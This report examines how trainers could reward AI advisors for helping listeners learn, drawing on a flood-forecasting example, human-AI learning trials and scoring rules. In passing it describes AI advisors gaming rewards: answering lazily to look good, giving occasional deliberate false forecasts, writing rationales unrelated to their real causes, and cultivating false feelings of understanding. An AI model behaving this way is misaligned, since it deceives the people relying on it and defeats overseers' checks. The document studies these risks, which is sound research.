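# How to reward AI advisors for passing on their reasons as well as for accurate answers

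## What a reward for correct answers leaves out

An AI advisor is an AI system that answers a question for someone who then has to act, such as a doctor choosing a test, an investor choosing a fund, or a town official deciding whether to close a road. The person who receives the advice is the listener, though in some training set-ups a second AI model stands in for that person. The trainer, usually the company that builds the advisor, sets the reward, which is the score that determines which of the advisor's habits training strengthens. An advisor can give an answer alone or with a rationale, meaning the reasons it states for the answer. Trainers mostly score the answer. This report is about what else they could reward if they want the listener to learn the reasons too.

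### Experts who do not care

The problem comes from *Human arguments and AI control*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. The post is part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano last edited the blog's page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, on 2 February 2016, so the post probably dates from about then or earlier. Explanation was hard to study in the AI systems of the time, so Christiano proposed using people as the model instead.

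Christiano imagines a group of experts advising a user who barely understands their field. They might be finance professionals helping a consumer pick financial products, or physicists helping an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. The experts care about neither the user nor the truth. The user has little time, and the field is full of unfamiliar concepts and hard reasoning, but the user still wants decisions nearly as good as the ones the experts would make if they cared. The user can influence the experts only through their incentives. Christiano assumes the user can set these almost at will, because someone who trains an AI system has about that much control over its reward.

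Rewarding correct answers works well where the user can test the result. Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, another of Christiano's posts, gives the example of an employer who wants a good layout for the components on a chip. The employees are much smarter than the employer, but that hardly matters, because the employer can test each layout and pay by the result. Where no such test exists, an employer who pays for proposals that sound good will get employees who work on sounding good. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. They expected lazy and incorrect answers from the physicist, and the same from an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics.

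Christiano treated the explanation as a means of getting the user to the right decision, so a user who decided correctly and forgot the explanation by the next morning would still count as a success. But an advisor can fail to make the user any wiser, even when its answers are easy to test.

### How the reward works

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, each somewhat different. A scoring rule rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-rated attempts more likely. Over many thousands of questions, the model increasingly produces the kind of answers the scoring rule favours.

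Outcome-based reward is the simplest rule for rewarding correct answers. It gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it inexpensive and scalable wherever answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics, coding and games. *VeriGate* (2026) also rates outcome rewards as difficult to hack so long as the check itself is trustworthy. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Designers should therefore replace outcome-based reward with something vaguer only if they gain a lot by doing so.

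Training that rewards only correct answers treats all correct attempts alike, whatever reasons they give. A common version, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose a model tries a question four times and gets it right three times. The average score is 0.75, so each right attempt scores 0.25 above it and the wrong one 0.75 below, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong one less likely. If one right attempt contains a clear argument, another is a bare "yes", and the third reached "yes" through a blunder, training reinforces all three equally. If all four attempts had been right, training would have reinforced none of them, however much they differed in what a reader could learn from them.

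*AudioRSI* (2026) makes the same complaint about models that answer questions about sound recordings, where a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful analysis of the sound. The standard reward for these models also includes a bonus for output in the required format. A bonus of this kind would reward an advisor for filling in a section marked "reasons", whatever it wrote there.

Outcome-based reward does encourage some reasoning. Models often write out long working before they answer because it raises their chance of being correct. But they get no extra reward for reasoning that helps the listener, and if the trainer also penalizes length, they can increase their reward by leaving out text that serves only the listener.

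### The flood advisor

In an invented example, a town official has to decide whether to close roads near a river. An advisor forecasts, for one road at a time, whether the river will cover it by noon the next day. The town asks for 100 forecasts a year, only in cases where yes and no are about equally likely. The advisor is right 90% of the time, while the official working alone is right 60% of the time.

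Suppose there are two versions of the advisor: Advisor A gives only answers, and Advisor B gives the same answers with reasons. After a year, the town switches the advisor off and has only the official forecast.

| | Advisor A: answers only | Advisor B: answers and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's correct forecasts | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Outcome-based reward, 1 point each | 90 | 90 |
| Official alone, before the year | 60% | 60% |
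| Official alone, after the year | 60% | 75% |

The reward is identical, so training has no ground for preferring B. If B's explanations cost anything at all, training will prefer A.

Rewarding the advisor for the official's decisions during the year, instead of for its own answers, doesn't help much either. An official who copies the advisor gets 90 out of 100 right with either version. The 15-percentage-point difference appears only when the official works without the advisor, and neither reward depends on how well the official does then.

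The 60% figure for Advisor A's official is an assumption. A real official might learn some patterns from a year of answers given without reasons, or lose skill from lack of practice.

### What the official can do with reasons

The advisor gets ten forecasts a year wrong. If the official and the advisor make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 42 forecasts in 100, and the advisor is right in 36 of those. An official who has only the answer should therefore follow the advisor every time, and will score 90. To do better, the official has to overrule the advisor selectively. Because the advisor is right in 36 of the disagreements and wrong in only 6, overruling raises the score only if the official is more than six times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. A rationale can help the official tell which advice is wrong. For example, an official who knows that the sluice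 gate at the mill jammed on Tuesday can easily overrule "No flood, because the sluice gate at the mill is open."

After a year with Advisor B, an official also doesn't need to be as good at telling wrong advice from right for overriding the advisor to improve accuracy. An official who is right 75% of the time disagrees with the advisor on 30 forecasts in 100, and the advisor is right in 22.5 of those. Rejecting wrong advice a little more than three times as readily as right advice is therefore enough.

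People may not manage even that. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats advice-taking as telling correct advice from incorrect. It separates two ways a person with an AI advisor can fall short: taking too little of the advice, and being unable to tell good advice from bad. The reasons for the shortfall differed between its datasets. A rationale is meant to address the second problem, and it helps only if the listener can see the flaw in a bad rationale.

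Sharing reasons also lets the advisor and the official combine what they know. Suppose the advisor expects 40 millimetres of rain, which the town's drains can carry, and forecasts no flood. The official knows that leaves have blocked the main drain but expects a dry night, and so also forecasts no flood. Pooling their answers would make them more confident that the road won't flood. If they shared their reasons instead, they would forecast a flood, because the rain is coming and the main drain is blocked. *Tell Me Why* (2025), which designs a way to pay people for honest reasons, starts from the idea that understanding why people believe something can lead to more accurate conclusions than pooling their beliefs alone. The paper presents this idea as common sense, and the drain example suggests that it is right.

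Reasons also help with cases the advisor never covered. An official who has learned that soaked ground sheds rain straight into the river can apply this to a new housing estate or a stream without a gauge. Applying an explanation to a new case without the advisor is called transfer. A year of yes-or-no answers about other roads would prepare the official for it much less well. The official needs the same ability when the advisor is unavailable, which may happen at a bad time, since the storm that floods the road can also cut the power.

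Finally, the advisor may not deserve trust. Suppose it gives a false forecast once a year, on the one road where someone gains from the flood. Its score drops from 90 to 89, but chance alone moves such a score by about three points from year to year, so the official can't tell from the record that the advisor is untrustworthy. With a rationale for that forecast, the official at least has claims to check. This protection is weak because the same advisor writes the rationale.

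### The case for answers alone

Teaching the official adds little if the advisor is accurate and always available. Copying the advisor's forecasts gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 75% for even the better-taught official working alone. Suppose the advisor is unavailable for 5 of the 100 forecasts. Advisor B's teaching then yields 0.75 more correct forecasts a year than Advisor A's. If each rationale takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes about eight hours. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm a wrongly open road would do, but much advice concerns decisions where a mistake would do less harm than a drowning.

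Research on advice gives this view some support. In the model of *Beyond AI advice*, taking more advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the human, and can worsen it when the human is more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how much the human's information overlaps with the AI's. People handle overlapping information badly. For example, an official who has read the same river gauge as the advisor may take their agreement as a second confirmation. Where the overlap is high, AI assistance for a human decision-maker is never the best arrangement in this framework. The best arrangement switches directly from the human deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. Some safety researchers even plan for deference, at least for much more powerful systems. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists deference to credible AI advisors among the arguments a developer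 might one day use to justify deploying an AI system.

Teaching can also make decisions worse while the person is still learning. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, show this with the example of a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection. An algorithm picks which tests the doctor sees, and the doctor interprets them. The true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, and so badly overrates the most informative test. Each test the doctor sees adds the square of the doctor's mistake about its weight to the expected error, and each hidden test adds the square of its true weight. Showing all three gives an expected error of 0.25 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.2525. Hiding the most informative test reduces it to 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925, and is the best choice for a single patient.

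Over a series of patients, showing the top test can become the better choice. Assume the doctor learns a test's true weight after one use. Showing all three tests adds a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Hiding the top test adds 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns that test's weight. By the third patient, teaching has the lower total loss (0.2525 against 0.2725). If the designer discounts the future, so that each patient counts for a fraction of the one before, teaching is better only when that fraction exceeds 0.64. Noti and colleagues add that in an emergency it may be best to work with what the human already understands, even if the human could learn. Their algorithm, unlike the flood advisor, aims to make the human's decisions accurate, but it still teaches only if its designer gives enough weight to future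 decisions.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, chose moves partly by searching through sequences of play, which a person can follow, and partly by using a neural network's estimate of how promising a position was. That estimate came from a vast number of games and has no short justification. Human experts run into a similar problem. Barnes and colleagues tried a physics question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos settled what happens, but neither their debaters nor their experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. An advisor rewarded only for what it can explain would have to withhold its answer about the slinky or make up an explanation.

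The case for bare answers is good when the advisor has earned trust. The flood advisor can earn it because everyone knows by noon whether the road is under water. The case is much weaker for advice that nobody can score afterwards, because the listener has no track record to trust. Christiano started from this problem.

### Three things "giving reasons" can mean

A designer who decides to pay for reasons still has to settle which kind, since the phrase covers three different goods.

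The listener may be able to use an advisor's reasons again. An official who is told "After nine wet days the ground is full, so anything over 20 millimetres runs straight into the river" can apply this next month to another road. The natural test is whether the listener can do something new afterwards, and *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a forum post on answers too complex for their readers, proposes measuring understanding with an exam.

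The reasons may instead be ones the listener can check. If the advisor calculates the water level in 400 lines of simple arithmetic, the official can go through them, find no mistake and close the road with confidence, but learn nothing that would help with the next decision. This may be exactly what the town needs for catching errors. A rule of thumb such as "close the road when the water reaches the second step of the bridge" is easy to use, but it gives the official almost no way to check tonight's forecast.

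An advisor's reasons can also mean whatever actually led it to its answer. A rationale can be true, usable and easy to check without having played any part in producing the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that models rewarded only for outcomes can learn shortcuts, including memorised patterns and surface cues unrelated to correct reasoning. The flood advisor might have learned that officials send longer messages when they are worried, and that worried officials are often right. It forecasts a flood because the message is long, then writes a sound paragraph about soaked ground. The official learns some real hydrology from the paragraph. But if the town starts sending its requests through a standard form, the forecasts will get worse, and nobody could have foreseen this from the year's rationales. A complete printout of the network's internal numbers would have included the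 real cause, but no official could have read it.

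## How to test whether the reasons got through

To find out whether a year of Advisor B's reasons taught the official anything, the town can test the official with the advisor switched off. A better score than last year's wouldn't prove that the reasons helped, because the official has also watched the river for another year and seen 100 answers. The town needs a trial that separates what the reasons taught from what the official would have learned anyway. Researchers have run many trials of AI help and learning, but few do this.

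### The design of a trial

Suppose a river authority runs the trial on several hundred officials from different towns.

1. Each official takes a pre-test alone, forecasting 25 past cases in which the authority knows what the river did.
2. A computer assigns each official at random to one of three groups, which get no advice, answers only, or answers with reasons.
3. All three groups work through the same further cases for the same length of time. The two advised groups see identical answers.
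4. Each official takes a post-test, meaning a test without the advisor after the advice has ended. It covers roads and storms that came up in none of the earlier steps.
5. A week or more later, each official takes another unaided test on fresh cases.

Without random assignment, the keenest officials might choose to see the reasons, and the authority would credit the advisor for results that came from their keenness. New cases prevent officials from answering from memory, so the post-test measures whether they can apply what they learned. The delayed test detects rules that officials remembered for ten minutes and then forgot. The authority should also keep everyone in the analysis, including officials who never opened a rationale, because dropping them would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

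The learning gain is the unaided score after the advice minus the score before it. Suppose all three groups score 40% on the pre-test.

| Group | Pre-test | Post-test | Learning gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Answers only | 40 | 52 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Answers with reasons | 40 | 64 | 24 | 0.40 |

The reasons account for 12 points, the difference between 64 and 52. Without the answers-only group, the estimate would have been 14, because it would have included the 2 points that officials gained just from seeing answers. Comparing only the bottom group's scores before and after would have given an estimate of 24, which also includes the 10 points that everybody gained from practice.

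Normalised gain allows for the fact that people who start high have less room to improve. With scores written as fractions, it is (post − pre) / (1 − pre), so the bottom group, which gained 0.24 of a possible 0.60, has a normalised gain of 0.40. The formula exaggerates falls from high scores. An official who drops from 0.9 to 0.8 gets −1, which looks like a total loss. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, use a variant called normalised change, which divides a fall by the starting score, so the same official gets −0.11. Neither version can show improvement in someone who starts with full marks, and it is safest to report the raw gain as well.

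To decide how many officials to recruit, the authority has to guess the size of the effect. Researchers often express it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If officials' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.27 standard deviations is 5.4 points. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found an effect of that size when they let students use AI. Trials usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

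2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.27² = 15.68 / 0.0729 ≈ 215

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and 0.84 sets the power. Three groups need about 645 officials.

Even that may be too few people, because the extra effect of reasons over bare answers is probably smaller than the effect of AI help over none, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If pre-test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with post-test scores, adjusting for them cuts the number needed to about 110 in each group.

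At $4 per person, one comparison of one advisor with 645 people costs about $2,600. That is affordable for checking a finished advisor, but reinforcement learning needs many thousands of scores. Trainers who want to reward advisors directly for how much people learn therefore mostly have to use simulated learners.

### Why not ask people whether they understood?

People are poor judges of how well they understood an advisor, so asking officials to rate their own understanding is less reliable than testing them, though it would be easier. People who feel sure they know how a zip works often find they can't explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent rationale can also make officials feel they understand when they don't, and an advisor rewarded for their ratings would learn to produce that feeling.

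*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy separately. The researchers gave 27 people hard visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating at three points. People got 37.0% right before any help and 49.8% right after seeing an AI's answer. Seeing the explanation as well barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

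Ratings can also fail to reflect learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test than students who weren't, yet rated their own knowledge only 0.02 points higher on a ten-point scale. A week later the actual advantage was 5.1 points. Students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have added 25.2 points to their own score, and students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.8. Because ratings can be too high or too low, a designer can't correct them by lowering them all.

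### Help that left people worse off alone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and others with a version with added instructions meant to protect learning. The plain chatbot raised grades during practice by 48%, and the version with added instructions raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had one.

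The guarded version removed most of this harm, but pupils who used it only matched the test scores of those who practised alone, according to KQED's news report on the trial, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A reward based on pupils' work during practice would have ranked both chatbots above having none, even though the guarded one had no measurable benefit and the unguarded one did harm.

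A few minutes of AI help may be enough to make people do worse once it is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and analysed results from 1,058. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had had the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

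The 17-point gap is probably too large because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak solvers could easily solve three with GPT-5 but not without it, so the analysis kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others. Liu and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the experiment, using an unaided pre-test to decide whom to drop. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, with reading-comprehension questions, gave 76% against 89%.

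After the second experiment, the researchers asked people with the AI how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers scored 65% on the final problems, and the 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%, about the same as the comparison group, who had no AI. The remaining 12% reported not using the AI at all, and they scored 89%, 12 points above the comparison group. Neither of these last two groups had any help, so the people who chose not to use the AI must have differed from the average in some way that three easy pre-test questions didn't detect. People who asked for hints may have differed too, so the scores don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe.

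Two experiments with logic puzzles tested reliance more closely. In both, people put six objects in order from a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with optional help, then alone again. The helper was a simulated AI that revealed the correct positions of some objects, so these are tests of answers without reasons. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how many positions it revealed and analysed results from 132 people. Those whose helper revealed three positions did better while they had it, and about as well afterwards as people who had never had help. Those whose helper revealed one position did no better at the time and somewhat worse afterwards, though the evidence that they did worse is weak (p = 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time). The researchers also matched 24 heavy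 users with people who had started at a similar level and used no AI. In the final phase, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99 for the non-users, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points from a participant's score for each request for help. Importantly, the researchers set the deduction, not the participants. People with the smaller deduction asked for help twice as often (6.67 times against 3.33). Their speed at placing objects correctly rose by 1.32 objects a minute over the session, compared with 1.66 for people with the larger deduction and 1.95 for people with no help. This order is consistent with help displacing learning, but with 124 people, the gap between the smaller-deduction group and the group without help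 passed only a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10% level). In a statistical model of each person's ability, greater improvement was associated with spending a larger share of time thinking before asking, and the number of requests made no further difference. A rough forecast from assisted scores also overestimated how well AI users would later do alone.

### Help whose effect lasted

Contractor and Reyes got a more encouraging result from a chatbot with no guardrails. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some students could use any AI tool, while the rest could use only ordinary sources such as web search and a library site. Everyone then took a short test alone and came back about a week later for a longer one.

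Students without AI got 56.3% right on the first test and 49.5% on the second. The AI group scored 6.7 points higher on the first and 5.1 points higher on the second. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations both times, because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. These figures include the roughly one third of the AI group who never opened the chatbot they had been given. For those who did use AI, the researchers estimate an immediate effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

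The trial had roughly half the people needed to reliably detect an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. It had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and small trials that do detect an effect tend to exaggerate it. The result (p = 0.034) is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about half a standard deviation. Some of the immediate gain may also have come from cheating. Students with AI broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the AI group's advantage on that test.

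The researchers had a language model read the students' conversations with the chatbot and label how they had used it. About half of those who used it had worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had made it do the work. The students who made it do the work wrote essays with AI that were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without it, but when they wrote alone a week later, their advantage was 0.02. The difference between the two kinds of use was less clear in the test scores. After a week, the gain was 0.29 for students who had worked with the AI and 0.19 for those who had handed the work over, which could easily be a chance difference in groups this small.

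Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, avoided the problem of self-selection by randomising how students used AI. Gallegos built a chatbot from the materials of an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two trials in the same semester. Before the midterm exam, some students received three emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. The emails raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but didn't improve grades. Before the final exam, a new random selection of students received three emails telling them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, generate practice questions and verify the answers.

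Among the 289 students in the second trial, those who got the guidance scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. The whole gain came from questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple choice. Everyone in both trials could use the chatbot, so the trials can't show whether students do better with it than without it. The emails also told students to practise, which might have helped even if they had used a different tool or no tool at all.

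### Separating the reasons from the answer

In most of these trials people could ask the AI for an answer, an explanation or both, so we can't tell from the results what the explanations contributed. Gajos and Mamykina controlled what people saw. They showed people pictures of two meals and asked, for example, which contained more fat. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times with different meals, first as a pre-test, then with help, and then as a post-test. Every participant received every kind of help, on different facts, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with each kind and needed fewer participants.

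People who saw both a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better choices at the time, but they learned little more than people who got no help and were told only whether they were right. Their normalised change from pre-test to post-test was 0.206, against 0.189 without help. The explanations were good enough to learn from, since people who read the same sentences after answering, and were also told whether they had been right, reached 0.325.

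Asking people to commit to an answer before showing them the recommendation and explanation didn't help either (0.121, against 0.157 for only telling them whether they were right). Leaving out the recommendation did help. People who read that avocados are high in fat, and had to work out for themselves which meal that pointed to, reached 0.342 against 0.138. They also chose well at the time. A repeat with new participants gave the same pattern.

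An advisor's designer could easily make this change. The advisor would tell the official that the ground is full and 25 millimetres of rain are coming, and leave the official to forecast whether it will flood. However, the nutrition explanations nearly gave the answer away, leaving people only one step to work out. An official might need ten steps and get one wrong, a risk that isn't worth taking on the night of a storm. Gajos and Mamykina also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255). Their AI was always right, and they tested learning only within the same short session.

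Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) came closest to the river authority's design in *Don't Be Fooled*. They asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six new ones alone. The AI's answers were always correct, but the researchers added a group, not in the river authority's design, for which they had the AI justify its answers with features of the wrong style.

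| Group | Correct with help | Post-test | Change from pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Answers with right reasons | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Answers with wrong reasons | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

Learning gains were the same for the group given right reasons and the group given bare answers. The reasons group scored 7 points higher on the post-test, but it had also started about 7 points ahead. Normalised gain, calculated from the group averages, slightly favours reasons (0.33 against 0.29). With 40 people in a group, a trial has 80% power only for effects of about 0.63 standard deviations or larger, so it is too small to distinguish a small benefit from none.

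People learned a good deal from answers alone. Twelve correctly labelled buildings are worked examples, and anyone who looks at them closely can find the pattern. The flood example assumed that a year of bare answers would leave the official at 60%. If forecasting roads is like sorting buildings, that assumption underestimates how much the official would learn from Advisor A, and Advisor B's lead is smaller than 15 points.

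The post-test results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong reasons damaged people's ability to do the task afterwards. The group given wrong reasons did not do significantly worse than any other, and it scored higher than it had on the pre-test. The harm showed up when people had to describe each style in writing. Those given wrong reasons scored 54.6%, against 62.4% for those given only answers. An official could similarly pick up false hydrology while forecasting about as well as before, and a post-test made up only of forecasts wouldn't reveal it. The river authority should therefore ask officials to explain some of their forecasts.

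Reasons can also help people use advice without teaching them anything. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, which is worse than if they had copied it every time. People who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). The flood official needs to overrule advice selectively in this way, although these people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The study didn't test people afterwards without the AI, so we don't know whether they became better at logic. A similar comparison with the visual puzzles found no benefit from explanations, perhaps because a reader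 can check an argument written in words more easily than a description of shapes.

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is how people use the AI. The evidence from people who chose their own way of using it is weak, as the 89% score in Liu and colleagues' experiment shows. But three sets of researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of using it. Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils a chatbot with safeguards, Gallegos sent advice by email, and Gajos and Mamykina removed the recommendation. In each case, people did better unaided when they had been left to do more of the thinking themselves.

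That can't be the full explanation, because Contractor and Reyes's students had an unrestricted chatbot and still gained on average. What the AI replaces probably matters too.

| Trial | What the comparison group did | When the test came | Effect on unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practised the same mathematics alone | After practice | Worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Practised the same kind of problem alone | At once | Worse |
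| Contractor and Reyes | Read and wrote with ordinary sources | At once and after a week | Better both times |
| Gallegos, guidance | Had the same chatbot without guidance | Final exam | Better |
| Gajos and Mamykina, reasons only | Chose alone, then learned if they were right | Within minutes | Better |

People who had GPT-5 solve their fraction problems missed up to 12 rounds of practice at the skill that Liu and colleagues then tested. Contractor and Reyes's students missed some writing practice, but the knowledge test didn't measure this because it asked about facts. They spent as long on the task as the others, with less of that time spent writing and more spent reading and searching. In ordinary life, as Contractor and Reyes point out, they might have taken the saved time off, and then the gain could disappear.

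Motivation may account for part of the difference. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether they were right or wrong and let them skip problems, so some of the drop may be lost patience rather than lost skill, whereas Contractor and Reyes gave out lottery tickets for correct answers. Results also depend on what researchers compare the AI with. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, found a gain of 17% with mathematics help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. It found no significant difference between ChatGPT's help and a human tutor's.

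Pooling the trials hasn't settled the question. Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, which average 0.18 standard deviations and range from clear harm to clear benefit. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no reliable differences by subject, length of study, type of task or version of the model. Such comparisons can easily miss real differences because the studies vary in many ways at once. A trial of a particular advisor with its own listeners is a better guide for its designer than the average.

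### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In all of these trials the researchers knew the right answers, and a textbook could have taught the same material. An advisor that knows things no person does is harder to test, because no person can write the questions and answers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried such a test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself.

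The researchers first searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, which they represented as patterns in its internal numbers that accompanied a particular kind of plan. They kept a concept only if it contained something absent from a collection of human games and another AI program could learn from examples of it. They then found chess positions that illustrated each concept, so nobody had to put it into words.

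Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each first solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen move and the lines of play it had calculated. Finally, they tried the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | In puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
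| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to draw a black pawn forward, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. With the pawn out of place, White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing AlphaZero's lines. After missing all four puzzles on this concept in the first round, the grandmaster solved two of the four new ones.

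Another concept involved taking space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle after seeing the examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that a player's training in the usual principles of chess may make such a concept harder to apply. Several times a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move in the written comments and then chose a different one, which counted as a wrong answer.

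Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement for people with so little left to learn from other humans, but without a comparison group, we can't tell what caused it. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have noticed that the answer was usually the surprising move. Schut and colleagues could have tested this by showing some grandmasters examples of an unrelated concept before the final puzzles.

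Another problem is that the test counted a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so a grandmaster could score well by learning to predict AlphaZero without understanding why its moves were good. Testers can avoid this in chess by having a strong program play on from the grandmaster's move and from AlphaZero's to see which does better. The river authority can also check answers independently, because it knows by noon whether each forecast was right. Without an independent check, a post-test can show only that the listener has come to agree with the advisor.

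## Paying for improvement in the listener's forecast

A full trial takes too long to run every time a trainer wants to give a reward. A quicker method is to ask the official for the probability of a flood before and after the advice, wait until noon to see whether it floods, and reward the advisor for how much better the second forecast was than the first. This requires one official, one road, two probabilities and a formula for scoring forecasts.

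### How to score a forecast

Paying officials the probability they gave to what actually happened encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose an official believes a flood has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but reporting 100% would earn 0.70.

A proper scoring rule pays most, on average, to forecasters who report what they believe. One familiar example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. These are the scores for an official who believes 70%:

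| Reported chance of flood | Score if it floods | Score if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

An official who reported 100% and was wrong would lose an infinite amount, so anyone using this rule with real people has to prevent reports of 0% or 100%. The quadratic score, 1 − (report − outcome)², avoids the problem because it always stays between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 for a flood and 0 for none.

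A market scoring rule pays for the change in score. Robin Hanson proposed such rules in 2003 for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. If the official moves from 50% to 70% and the road floods, the advisor earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. If the road stays dry, the advisor loses 0.51. When 70% is the right forecast, the advisor earns 0.08 on average. An advisor that talked the official up to 90% on the same evidence would lose 0.07 on average, so the rule discourages overselling.

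If a second advisor moves the official from 70% to 90% and the road floods, it earns 0.25. The two advisors' payments add up to what one advisor would have earned for the whole move. If the official starts at 50%, the town never pays more than ln 2, or 0.69, in total for a road.

A single payment is weak evidence of whether an advisor's reasons help. An advisor that always moves the official from 50% to a justified 70% would need about 90 forecasts before its average payment was two standard errors above zero. Training on such payments can also reinforce bad arguments when the outcome happens to favour them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model on one realised outcome can lead it to rationalise that outcome.

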